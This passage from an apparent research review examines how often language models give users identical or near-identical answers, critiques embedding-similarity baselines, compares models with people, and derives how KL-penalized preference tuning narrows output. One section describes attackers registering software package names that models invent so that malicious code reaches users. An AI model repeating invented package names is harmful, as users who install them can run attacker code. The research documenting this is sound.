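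The stricter rule for a match explains much of the difference. Suppose two users each get a list of five brands, and each place on the list has a 40 percent chance of showing them the same brand. If the places are independent, the lists will match in two places on average, but they will match completely only about 1 percent of the time (0.4⁵). SparkToro's result is good evidence that complete lists rarely repeat, but it doesn't show how often two users see the same brand.

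A short part of a longer text, however, such as a title or a name, can repeat often. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models for *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, using five simple prompts such as "Write a story." Of the stories by Claude Haiku 4.5, 56 percent had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Two of its users would therefore get the same title at least 31 percent of the time. The name "Elias" appeared in 26.5 percent of the stories from all four models.

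### Invented software packages

Exact repeats can also be dangerous when the repeated answer is wrong. Programmers usually use some packages of ready-made code, which they download by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model writes code, it sometimes includes a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and upload malicious code, which then runs on the computer of anyone who follows the model's suggestion. The attack is worthwhile only if the model gives the same invented name to many users.

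Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, took 500 prompts that had led a model to invent a package and sent each one ten more times. The invented name came back in all ten runs for 43 percent of the prompts and in none for 39 percent. It came back more than once for 58 percent. These figures imply that if one user receives an invented name, a second user who sends the same prompt has a chance of between 46 and 57 percent of receiving it too.

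However, Spracklen and colleagues found that 81 percent of the distinct invented names in their larger test were each produced by only one of the 16 models. An attacker who studied one model could therefore expect to reach many of its users but few users of the other models.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, sent the same prompts to five newer models and found that 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Each prompt got only one reply, so the study can't show how often a name returns when another user sends the same request. But Claude Haiku 4.5 did repeat names across its replies, using only 605 different ones in 1,098 mentions of invented packages. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so some of these errors would reach users whichever model they chose.

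Churilov also found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1 percent, within about six months. At least one of the 25 packages contained malicious code. Others may have been harmless, since researchers and security companies also register such names to keep attackers from using them.

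## Whether longer answers are near-identical, and compared with what

Two replies of a paragraph or longer almost never match word for word, but they can be so alike that a reader would take them for two drafts of one text. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers searched a public collection of people's conversations with a chatbot for requests that have many acceptable answers, selected about 26,000, and tested models on 100 of them. One request was for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model returned the same nine-word motto.

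Each model answered every request 50 times, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. A program scored the similarity of each pair of replies to the same request, up to a maximum of 1, and averaged the scores. For the 25 models that Jiang and colleagues report in detail, the average was above 0.8 in 79 percent of combinations of model and request, and above 0.9 in 44 percent. Replies from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

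These figures appear to show that most users get similar replies, but whether they do depends on what the score measures and what score varied replies would get.

### From two texts to one score

Jiang and colleagues ran every reply through an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 1,536 numbers. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in 1,536-dimensional space, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at a right angle. The cosine equals the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. If each text had only two numbers, (2, 1) and (1, 2) would score (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5), or 0.8.

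Embedding models learn to give related texts similar lists of numbers, so the similarity score rises with almost anything two texts share, including their subject, language, format, tone and ideas. Two replies to the same request share most of these features even if their ideas differ.

Jiang and colleagues also paired replies at random from the whole collection, and these pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Nearly all of them answer different requests, which makes 0.8 look extreme by comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues give the example of a blurb for an invented religion paired with a reply about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two writers answering the same request would score higher than that just by keeping to the subject, however original they were.

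### What two different ideas score

A stricter baseline is the score of two replies that answer the same request with different ideas. To estimate it, Schaeffer and colleagues used the original replies of 43 models, which Jiang's team had shared. For 50 requests, a program grouped the replies by their embeddings, and the researchers kept only pairs from different groups. For 15 requests, they had Claude Fable 5 read 100 replies per request and assign each reply one central idea, without using embeddings. Of the pairs with different ideas, 32 percent of those identified by the first method and 20 percent of those identified by the second scored above 0.8. Two replies can therefore score above the threshold even if one compares time to a river and the other compares it to a thief.

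An excess remains after this correction. In a run with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, Jiang and colleagues found that 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8. That is 1.9 times the first method's rate for different ideas and 3.1 times the second's. The shares under ordinary sampling were at least as high.

The true excess could be larger or smaller. The stricter baseline contains only replies from language models, so any style that models share when writing on one subject raises the baseline and makes the excess look smaller than it would against human writing. But most pairs in a pool of 43 models come from two different models, whereas Jiang and colleagues compared each model with itself. Part of the excess may therefore come from one model's habits of phrasing instead of repeated ideas.

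An average of 0.8 cannot be converted into a collision probability, because the baseline varies from request to request. Suppose that two replies with the same idea score 0.9. If replies with different ideas score 0.7, an average of 0.8 means that half of all pairs share an idea, so *C* is 0.5. If replies with different ideas score 0.3, *C* is 0.83. If they score 0.8, even 50 replies with 50 different ideas would average 0.8. These baselines are realistic. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the grouping program, the typical score for different ideas ranged from 0.26 for one request to 0.90 for another.

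A single score is also weak evidence of whether two answers share an idea. Given one pair that shares an idea and one that doesn't, the pair that shares an idea scores higher only about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, and the caption under the main results now describes the random pairs as "only a reference for the similarity scale, not a matched baseline". They also acknowledge that embedding similarity may not capture every way creative replies differ. The 79 percent figure is still valid as a measurement, and Schaeffer and colleagues obtained an average of 0.805 from 15 mostly newer models on a different set of requests. By this measure, newer models have not become noticeably more varied.

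### One metaphor for time

The main example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The 25 models wrote 1,250 replies, and a plot of the replies' embeddings shows two clusters. Replies in the larger cluster describe time as a river, and those in the smaller one describe it as a weaver.

A plot on paper can show only two of the 1,536 dimensions, or two combinations of them. Jiang and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations along which the points differ most. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the analysis with 15 models and 750 replies, the top two combinations captured only 35 percent of the variation, so replies that look close together in the plot may be far apart in the full space. Three grouping programs that used more of the dimensions divided the replies in Jiang and colleagues' data into 4, 5 and 42 groups, which mainly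 shows that the count depends on the program.

For a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 read their 750 replies and record what each compared time to. "River" appeared in 80.5 percent, followed by "sculptor" with 18.4 percent, "pickpocket" with 16.4 percent and "weaver" with 13.6 percent. The shares exceed 100 percent in total because some replies offered several metaphors. Another 33 comparisons were rarer, most of them appearing in fewer than seven replies each. In replies from the original study, "river" reached 90.2 percent, while weaving made up 3.3 percent and was not even the second most common choice. The replies have one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones, rather than the two clusters the original paper described.

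This correction makes the example stronger evidence of collisions. The tail comes largely from five models that often offer several metaphors in one reply, and 26 of the 37 comparisons never appear as a reply's only metaphor. Of the 617 replies that gave just one, 85 percent used "river". Two of those replies picked at random make the same comparison about 73 percent of the time (a *C* of about 0.73), for an effective number of 1.4. Two equally large clusters would have given a *C* of 0.5 and an effective number of 2.

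Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute that the answers concentrate on one metaphor. They think the rarer answers matter because these include alternatives that a differently worded prompt might bring out.

Time is also a favorable example for the original claim. Schaeffer and colleagues chose eleven other subjects before collecting any data, and replies from the same model were more alike about time than about any of the others. The table shows six of the twelve subjects. The last column comes from a separate labeling of 100 replies per subject, which allowed only one idea per reply.

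| Subject of the metaphor | Average similarity within one model | Share of the most common idea across 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.85 | 68% |
| Change | 0.85 | 72% |
| Hope | 0.84 | 24% |
| Nature | 0.79 | 23% |
| Travel | 0.77 | 42% |
| Food | 0.74 | 24% |

The limits used earlier for one-word answers put the chance that two replies from the pool share an idea between 46 and 68 percent when the subject is time, but only between 5 and 23 percent when it is nature. Hope is puzzling because its similarity score is nearly the same as that for time, but its top idea is far less common. Each model might repeat its own metaphor for hope, which would raise similarity within models without making any one metaphor common across them. Or the replies might share a tone and a sentence pattern that the embedding model counts as similarity. The table doesn't provide enough information to tell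 which explanation is right.

Even for metaphors about time, the figures don't show that models repeat themselves more than people do. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people might choose it just as often. Jiang and colleagues collected no human replies. Schaeffer and colleagues paid participants to reply to three requests, but did not use the replies because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

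### How wording distorts the comparison

Comparing people with models by embedding similarity creates a further problem, because people differ more in how they write. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked for ideas for fitness products. One person suggested eating more fruit and vegetables every day to strengthen the body, and another suggested eating plenty of fruit every day and listed some kinds. These nearly identical ideas scored only 0.37 for similarity. A model proposed a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, and both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. These scored 0.71, although they are different products.

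Both errors widen the apparent gap between people and models. To avoid them, Deng and colleagues used language models to sort every idea by which of 9 areas of fitness it served (such as strength or recovery), which of 9 psychological needs it met (such as fun or convenience) and which of 10 product forms it took (such as an app or a wearable device). Sorting with a second model gave the same overall results.

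Ninety-nine people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions each produced ten ideas in sequence. The first ideas best represent what two users with fresh sessions would get, because later ideas depend on earlier ones. On average, the first ideas of two people differed in 2.39 of the three features, and those of two sessions in 1.55, so the share of matching features was 20 percent for people and 48 percent for sessions. With that share as the similarity score, *R* is about 2.4.

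The gap was wider for a newer model. Ten first ideas from GPT-5.6 Sol covered 4.2 of the 28 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for people. The minimum is three, since every idea has an area, a need and a form. Ten users who each asked GPT-5.6 Sol for one fitness product would have received close variations on a single concept.

When Deng and colleagues scored the same ideas with embeddings, the standardized gap between people and GPT-4o was two to three times as large. Much of the gap in embedding-based studies may therefore reflect phrasing, but a substantial difference in content remained in this experiment. The evidence covers only one kind of product, and the categories are broad enough to group quite different products together.

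### People and models with the same requests

The Hivemind study had no human replies for comparison, but Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) included them in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, using a collection of chats in which volunteers had written the answers. They picked 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, most with answers from at least three people, and had 23 models with downloadable weights answer each prompt 50 times. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two different people. By this measure, switching models closed about half the gap between a single model and different people.

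*R* is only 1.3 here, but its upper limit is 1.52. Davey and colleagues repeated the comparison without an embedding model, using the four-character sequences in each text ("river" contains "rive" and "iver"). They divided the number of distinct sequences found in both texts by the number found in at least one. This gave 0.275 for two texts from one model and 0.133 for texts from two people, an *R* of 2.1. Models wrote about four times as much as people, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the result.

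The character test rules out the possibility that the gap is an artifact of embeddings. It does not answer Deng and colleagues' objection, since shared character sequences depend even more directly on wording. Davey and colleagues have shown that a model's answers resemble each other as texts more than people's answers do, in all 13 languages. Some of that resemblance is bound to be the style of a single author, since one model wrote all of its answers while a different person wrote each human answer. Davey and colleagues also warn that a low score can be a sign of failure. Some of the smallest models looked varied in Japanese and Basque because they had produced incoherent strings of characters.

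Creativity tests reduce the influence of style by requiring very short answers. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three such tests to 102 people and seven models from different developers. In the Alternative Uses Test, participants list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork or a pair of pants. In Forward Flow, they start from a given word and write down the next word that comes to mind, then the next, up to 20 times. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible.

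Individually, the models did about as well as people, scoring slightly higher for originality on two of the tests and slightly lower on Forward Flow. But the models' answers varied much less from one another than people's did. The table gives the average distance between two participants' answers, which is 1 minus their embedding similarity, so higher numbers mean more variety.

| Test | Two models | Two people |
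|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Alternative Uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The second row controls for the form of the answers. Models at first described their uses at greater length than people did, which could have made the models' answers look alike. Wenger and Kenett reworded the instructions until the lengths roughly matched, and then compared only the one-word uses. The gap shrank by about half, from 0.28 to 0.14, although one-word uses may also differ from longer ones in content. The remaining gap cannot come from grammar or length. Models were also less varied than people on Forward Flow and the Divergent Association Task, which fix the form of the answer from the start.

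Participants recruited online may use chatbots to answer, which would make people look more uniform than they are. To check for this, Wenger and Kenett compared their participants with people who had taken the same tests in person in earlier studies, and found broadly similar variety in both groups.

Their study compares different models with one another, so it does not directly measure how often two users of one model get similar answers. The gap is probably at least as wide for users of a single model, since Davey and colleagues found that answers from one model were more alike than answers from two. The seven models are also old, and more recent ones seem closer together. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports that the average distance between different providers' models on the same kind of test fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 over three years of releases.

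### Which baseline supports which claim

| Baseline | What a higher match rate or similarity score would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to unrelated prompts | The replies address the same request | Whether their ideas repeat |
| Different ideas for the same prompt | The replies are more alike than the request alone makes them | Whether people would vary more |
| A human crowd | The model offers less variety than people working separately | What causes the difference |
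| The ideal spread for the task | The model falls short of what the user needs | Whether people would do any better |
| A base model | The tuned model has less variety than its predecessor | Whether it has less than people |

For the second premise, a human crowd is the most relevant baseline, because the worry about homogenization concerns people taking ideas from a model that they would otherwise have thought of themselves. One could object that comparing one model with many people is unfair, since a single person writing 50 metaphors about time in 50 separate sittings might also keep comparing it to a river. Davey and colleagues reply that most people hear from many different humans but consult the same model. This seems right for a service with millions of users, but it would be less convincing for a novelist who uses a model in place of one regular co-author.

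The crowd also has to resemble the people the model would replace. Volunteers who answer chatbot prompts, students who list trees and paid participants who invent fitness products may each be more or less varied than professional writers or designers. Chatbot use among participants is a growing problem, and Deng and colleagues excluded 22 of their 121 participants for spending more than a tenth of the session on other screens. If some chatbot users remain in the sample, the human baseline will be too uniform and *R* too low. The models still came out less varied, so this bias makes the direction of the existing results more credible. The size of the difference is much less certain, with values of *R* from 1.3 to 2.4 on different measures.

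When a task has an ideal spread of answers, as with random numbers for a raffle, that spread is the better standard. A company collecting product ideas may also want them spread over all the promising options, including those that few people think of. Metaphors and stories have no agreed ideal spread, so a researcher who picked one would mostly be stating a preference.

A base model is a natural baseline for testing the third premise, that tuning is responsible, but it is hard to use. It gives coherent answers only with special prompting, which would itself affect how varied the answers are. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, ran the 100 Hivemind requests on successive versions of several models but left the base models out of that comparison. In a separate test, they found that base models also settled on favorite metaphors under some prompts.

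## Why preference tuning can narrow a model's output

The third premise is that tuning removes variety the base model had. The mathematics of preference tuning gives several reasons to expect this loss and shows which settings would make it larger or smaller.

### The objective and its solution

In RLHF, a reply's reward is the score that a scoring model gives it. If a language model were trained only to maximize its average reward, its best strategy would be to give the top-scoring reply every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this distribution collapse. It can still happen when several replies tie for the top score, because a model that always gives the same one still earns the maximum reward (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Diverse Preference Optimization*).

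Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, meaning the model as it was before preference tuning. The objective becomes

average reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the replies that the new model gives. KL is zero if no probability has changed, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

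At the best balance between the two terms, shifting a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total. This requires reward − β × log(new probability / old probability) to be the same for every reply, which gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results need rescaling to add up to 1. If two replies were equally likely before tuning and one scores 0.1 higher, the higher-scoring reply becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 0.1, and 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.01. Skobelev and colleagues note that DPO fits a model of the same form.

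Replies with equal rewards keep their old odds relative to each other, whatever β is. If raters gave equally good replies exactly equal scores, the ideal solution would make bad replies less likely without changing the relative odds of the good ones. An explanation of why preference tuning narrows the choice among good replies must therefore include a reason why their scores would differ.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

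*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that preference tuning can narrow a model's output because of typicality bias, which is raters' preference for familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and that they more readily believe statements that are easy to process.

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of replies that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured each reply's typicality as the average log probability per token that a base model gave it. They estimated a weight, α, for how strongly a difference in typicality affected which reply got the higher helpfulness rating. It was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with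 another, each with a standard error of 0.07. A reply one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59 percent chance of getting the higher rating, compared with 50 percent if typicality made no difference.

In four other collections, the preferred reply was the more typical one in 54 to 62 percent of pairs. This is weaker evidence because the pairs were not matched for correctness, so the typical replies may have been better. In one of these collections, GPT-4 rated the replies instead of people. Even the HelpSteer result may partly reflect quality, since one of two equally correct replies can be more helpful because it is clearer, and clear text may also be more predictable.

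Developers also use language models as raters. If tuning made these models prefer predictable text, each generation of raters could pass a stronger bias on to the next. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two families of small models, asking the version from each stage of training which of two stories was better. The tuned versions wrote more predictable stories than their base models, but as judges, none picked the more predictable story even one percentage point more often than its base model did. The test used only ten story prompts, so an increase of up to about 5 points remains possible. One family leaned slightly towards predictable stories at every stage and the other did not, which suggests that the bias varies more among model raters than the HelpSteer result might imply.

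### How a bias sharpens the odds

Zhang and colleagues model the reward, apart from noise, as

reward = true quality + α × log(old probability)

Putting this into the solution above gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

because exp((α/β) × log(old probability)) is the old probability raised to the power α/β. Among equally good replies the last factor is the same for all and drops out. Their new probabilities are the old ones raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled. This power is greater than 1 whenever raters favor typical text, so common replies gain at the expense of rare ones.

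For example, suppose a model chooses among three equally good metaphors with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β. The power is then 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their total of 0.16 gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. *C* rises from 0.38 to 0.64. The table shows how the result depends on the ratio of α to β.

| α/β | Power | New probabilities | *C* | Effective number of answers |
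|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.78, 0.17, 0.05 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.95, 0.04, 0.004 | 0.91 | 1.1 |

The order of the three metaphors never changes. If typicality bias were the whole explanation, then among equally good answers, the one a tuned model gives most often would always be the one its starting model gave most often.

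The formula doesn't show how large the effect is in practice. With the measured α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, the power would seem to be 6.7. But Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply. For a reply of 100 tokens, α must therefore be divided by 100, which gives 0.0057 and a power of 1.06. That would barely change probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which would become 0.51, 0.30 and 0.19.

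A one-token answer needs no conversion, so the power would be 6.7. A 100-token reply would reach the same power only if β were 0.001. Typicality bias should therefore narrow one-word answers much more than paragraphs, unless the penalty is very weak. This calculation assumes that the bias in HelpSteer is equally strong for replies of every length, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

### Small gaps in score and weak penalties

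Preference tuning could narrow a model's output even without typicality bias. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that under common settings, even a model that solved the penalized objective perfectly would concentrate on few replies, so better data or more computing power would not restore the variety.

A weak penalty is one such setting. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as commonly used. At that value, if two replies start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher, it becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. Even a gap of 0.005 would make it 148 times as likely. A scoring model is unlikely to measure the merit of two good slogans that precisely, so an arbitrary quirk in its scores could determine which slogan nearly every user gets.

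When training models on math, developers often give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer a reward of 0. Tuning then leaves the odds of the correct answers relative to one another unchanged, so a correct answer that was rare compared with the others stays rare compared with them.

GX-Chen and colleagues tried this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. They repeated the training with several values of β. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which had been more likely at the start.

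The ideal solution can't fully explain this, because equal rewards should have preserved the old odds. A likely explanation is that the penalty for dropping one number is tiny. If both had started at 50 percent, always answering 1 would produce a KL of 0.69. With a β of 0.001, the penalty would be 0.0007, compared with a reward of 1 for every correct answer. Chance fluctuations during training could easily outweigh that penalty. Actual training can therefore narrow a model's output more than the formula predicts.

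### One score for raters who disagree

Raters also differ in taste, and preference tuning usually combines their judgments into a single score. Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer birthday poems that rhyme, 30 percent prefer ones that don't, and the model initially writes both kinds equally often. Scoring models commonly follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two outputs' scores is the natural log of the odds that a rater prefers the first output to the second. Here the odds are 7 to 3 in favor of rhyme, so rhyming poems score 0.85 higher.

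In the solution above, the odds of a rhyming poem after tuning are 7/3 raised to the power 1/β. With a β of 1, the model writes 70 percent rhyming poems, matching the raters. With a β of 0.5, it writes 84 percent. With a β of 0.1, only about one poem in 4,800 does not rhyme, although 30 percent of the raters preferred poems that don't. Recruiting more raters would not change these figures if they were split in the same way. Skobelev and colleagues also argue that these mechanisms persist however much preference data developers collect. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF with a single reward amplified majority preferences to near-total dominance.

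A single score can even favor an answer that few people like best. Skobelev and colleagues cite a result that combining the preferences of raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how well it does on average against all the others. For example, if 45 percent of raters rank three poems in the order A, C, B, another 45 percent rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 10 percent put C first, then C wins.

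C beats A in 55 percent of comparisons, because the raters who like B best and those who like C best both prefer C to A. It beats B just as often. C therefore gets the highest score, although 90 percent of raters like another poem better. If the three poems were equally likely before tuning and β is 0.1, the tuned model will give C to 79 percent of users.

### Unequal quality and stronger penalties

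The power of 1 + α/β applies only among equally good replies. According to the formula, preference tuning makes a rare reply more likely than a common one if the rare reply's advantage in true quality exceeds (α + β) × log(*k*), where *k* is how many times more likely the common reply was before tuning. Zhang and colleagues respond that their argument requires only approximately equal quality. That condition is plausible for names, jokes and metaphors, where many answers are about equally good. It is less plausible for a programming task with a few good solutions and many poor ones, where users would want the poor ones to disappear.

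Developers could also set β higher, which would weaken the effects of typicality bias, arbitrary score gaps and majority taste, since all three depend on dividing by β. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every answer some probability, the ideal solution under the penalty does too, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. But the proof shows only that each answer's probability stays above zero, and it could be as low as one in 10^43. The collision rate depends on how large the probabilities are, and the proof sets no useful limit on that.

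A stronger penalty preserves the starting model's faults along with its variety. Lanchantin and colleagues argue that developers therefore can't raise β freely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing average reward, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. Some developers leave the penalty out. Karouzos and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, a family of openly released models, has none.

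### Rewarding variety directly

The standard objective does nothing to discourage repetition. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called DARLING that does. During training, the model writes eight replies to each prompt, and a classifier decides which replies have the same meaning. DARLING then multiplies each reply's quality score by the share of the other seven replies that differ from it. If five of the eight replies contain the same joke, each of those five keeps three sevenths of its score, while a reply with a unique joke keeps its full score.

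Li and colleagues compared DARLING with ordinary reinforcement learning, starting from two Llama chatbots. They counted distinct answers with NoveltyBench and measured quality as a win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Starting model | Training | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| | Ordinary | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
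| Llama 3.3 70B | None added | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| | Ordinary | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Ordinary training improved quality but reduced variety, by more than half in the smaller model, while DARLING improved both. Before DARLING training, the larger model recommended Amazon all four times Li and colleagues asked it where to shop for a leather wallet. Afterwards, it recommended Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

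The gain in distinct answers may be overstated, because Li and colleagues trained DARLING's classifier on the same human judgments that underlie NoveltyBench's classifier. The starting models had also already been preference-tuned, so the experiment shows that further preference tuning can preserve variety, but not that DARLING restores the variety of a base model.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), by other researchers, tested DARLING on Qwen3-8B and found a smaller benefit. With training prompts like those Li and colleagues had used, the average embedding distance between replies rose from 0.16 to 0.23, and accuracy on seven general tests hardly changed. With a different mix of prompts, the distance rose to 0.31, but accuracy fell from 62.9 to 57.9 percent.

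GX-Chen and colleagues derive a remedy from the formula. They raise the reward of each rare but good reply just enough to cancel its lower starting probability, so that in the ideal solution all replies above a quality threshold are equally likely. With this change, many runs of the test with the numbers 1 and 2 ended in a nearly even split. The benefit was less clear for a chatbot answering creative questions. The better of two versions gave 4.6 distinct answers on average, compared with 4.0 after ordinary training, but variety did not increase when measured by embedding similarity.

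*Forty Shades of Blue* mainly proposes training one model to play six numbered roles. The system message contains only a line such as "You are role 1", and a reply receives a bonus for differing from the other roles' replies if it is also good enough. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the starting model. These gains depend on using different role numbers in the prompt. Without a number, the model returns to its standard behavior. A chatbot service would therefore have to assign different numbers to different users for the method to make their answers less alike.

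## Where in training the narrowing appears

Only measurements can show how much SFT narrows a model's output in practice, and how much preference tuning then narrows it further. Researchers measure this by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developer saved after each stage of training.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2024), an early study, found that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied. According to Skobelev and colleagues, the loss appeared on several measures of wording and meaning. Kirk's team found no meaningful difference in variety when models followed general instructions, so the effect of tuning already seemed to depend on the task.

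### Comparing tuned models with base models

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) compared the tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with its base model. Each model gave ten replies, at a temperature of 1.0, to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer with a misconception. A program then grouped replies that shared enough wording. The tuned model's ten replies all fell into one group for 57 of the 200 questions, compared with 2 for the base model. On average, the tuned model's replies formed 3.6 groups per question and the base model's formed 9.3.

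Replies from other tuned models were much less repetitive. All ten replies fell into one group on 5.5 percent of the questions for Llama 3.2 3B and 1 percent for Mistral 7B. Mistral's rate was no higher than the Qwen base model's, although Mistral's replies formed somewhat fewer groups (7.9 on average).

Qwen's rate depends heavily on the method. The models could write at most 40 tokens, and short replies overlap more easily. On 50 of the questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens cut the share whose replies all fell into a single group from 32 to 8 percent. But Liu also reports a share of 33.5 percent for 200-token replies to 200 questions, so the effect of length is unclear. The grouping rule matters too. Programs that group replies only if each logically implies the other found a single group for 6 to 9 percent of the 200 questions. On the full set of 790 questions, grouping by embeddings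 instead of shared wording raised the share from 40 to 79 percent. The gap between the tuned model and its base model is more reliable than any of these percentages, because the base model's rate stayed near zero at every reply length.

Agreement on these questions isn't always a loss. When Liu asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, all ten replies correctly said that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly.

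### SFT or preference tuning

Qwen had the largest loss, but its developer has not released separate checkpoints for the stages of tuning, so Liu could not tell which stage caused it. Liu therefore repeated the test on two model families with public checkpoints, Zephyr and Tulu 3. The developers of both used SFT and then DPO, and the final version of Tulu 3 also went through a round of reinforcement learning.

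| Family and base model | Measure | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (Mistral 7B) | Questions with a single group | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| | Average number of groups | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Questions with a single group | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| | Average number of groups | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that DPO is mainly responsible, because Zephyr's share of questions with a single group rose most at that stage, from three questions to eight. But the average number of groups, which uses all 200 questions, fell about equally at SFT and DPO. A separate measurement of token entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens, supports Liu's conclusion better. Entropy fell from 1.18 to 1.06 at SFT and then to 0.78 at DPO.

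In Tulu, the later stages restored most of the small loss from SFT. Zephyr and Tulu used the same penalty strength in DPO, a β of 0.1, so β can't explain why their results differ. But Zephyr's developers used a single collection of preference comparisons, while Tulu's used a mixture from several domains and corrected for the tendency to prefer longer answers.

Fortier and colleagues place the narrowing earlier. They ran the 100 open-ended Hivemind requests on checkpoints of Tulu 3 and Olmo 3, with 50 replies per request, and measured the replies' embedding similarity. For the two sizes of Olmo, average similarity was already 0.79 and 0.81 after SFT, and it rose only to 0.83 and 0.84 by the end of tuning. The requests with the most uniform replies were largely the same after SFT and after later stages. They conclude that the later stages mostly raise overall similarity without changing which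 requests it affects.

Tulu fits this account less well. Its two sizes scored 0.71 and 0.73 after SFT, and DPO raised them to 0.80 and 0.82. Since replies with different ideas often score around 0.7, Tulu's replies may still have been quite varied after SFT, and DPO may have removed much of that variety. Without scores for the base models, these figures can't show whether SFT or DPO had the larger effect.

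The two studies also seem to disagree about what happened to Tulu after SFT. Liu found slightly more variety, while Fortier and colleagues found clearly less. Both could be right, because Liu counted shared wording in short factual answers and Fortier and colleagues measured overall similarity in open-ended replies. DPO could make metaphors and stories more alike without making the wording of factual answers more uniform.

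The census of one-word answers supports the earlier date for the narrowing. Parikh tested checkpoints from three openly documented tuning pipelines and found that SFT moved answers the most towards those other models give, while later stages changed little. The test measured conventionality rather than repetition, although the two tended to go together across the census. Parikh cites earlier work showing that tuning concentrates probability most at the start of a reply, which would especially affect one-word answers.

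### The same methods with different data

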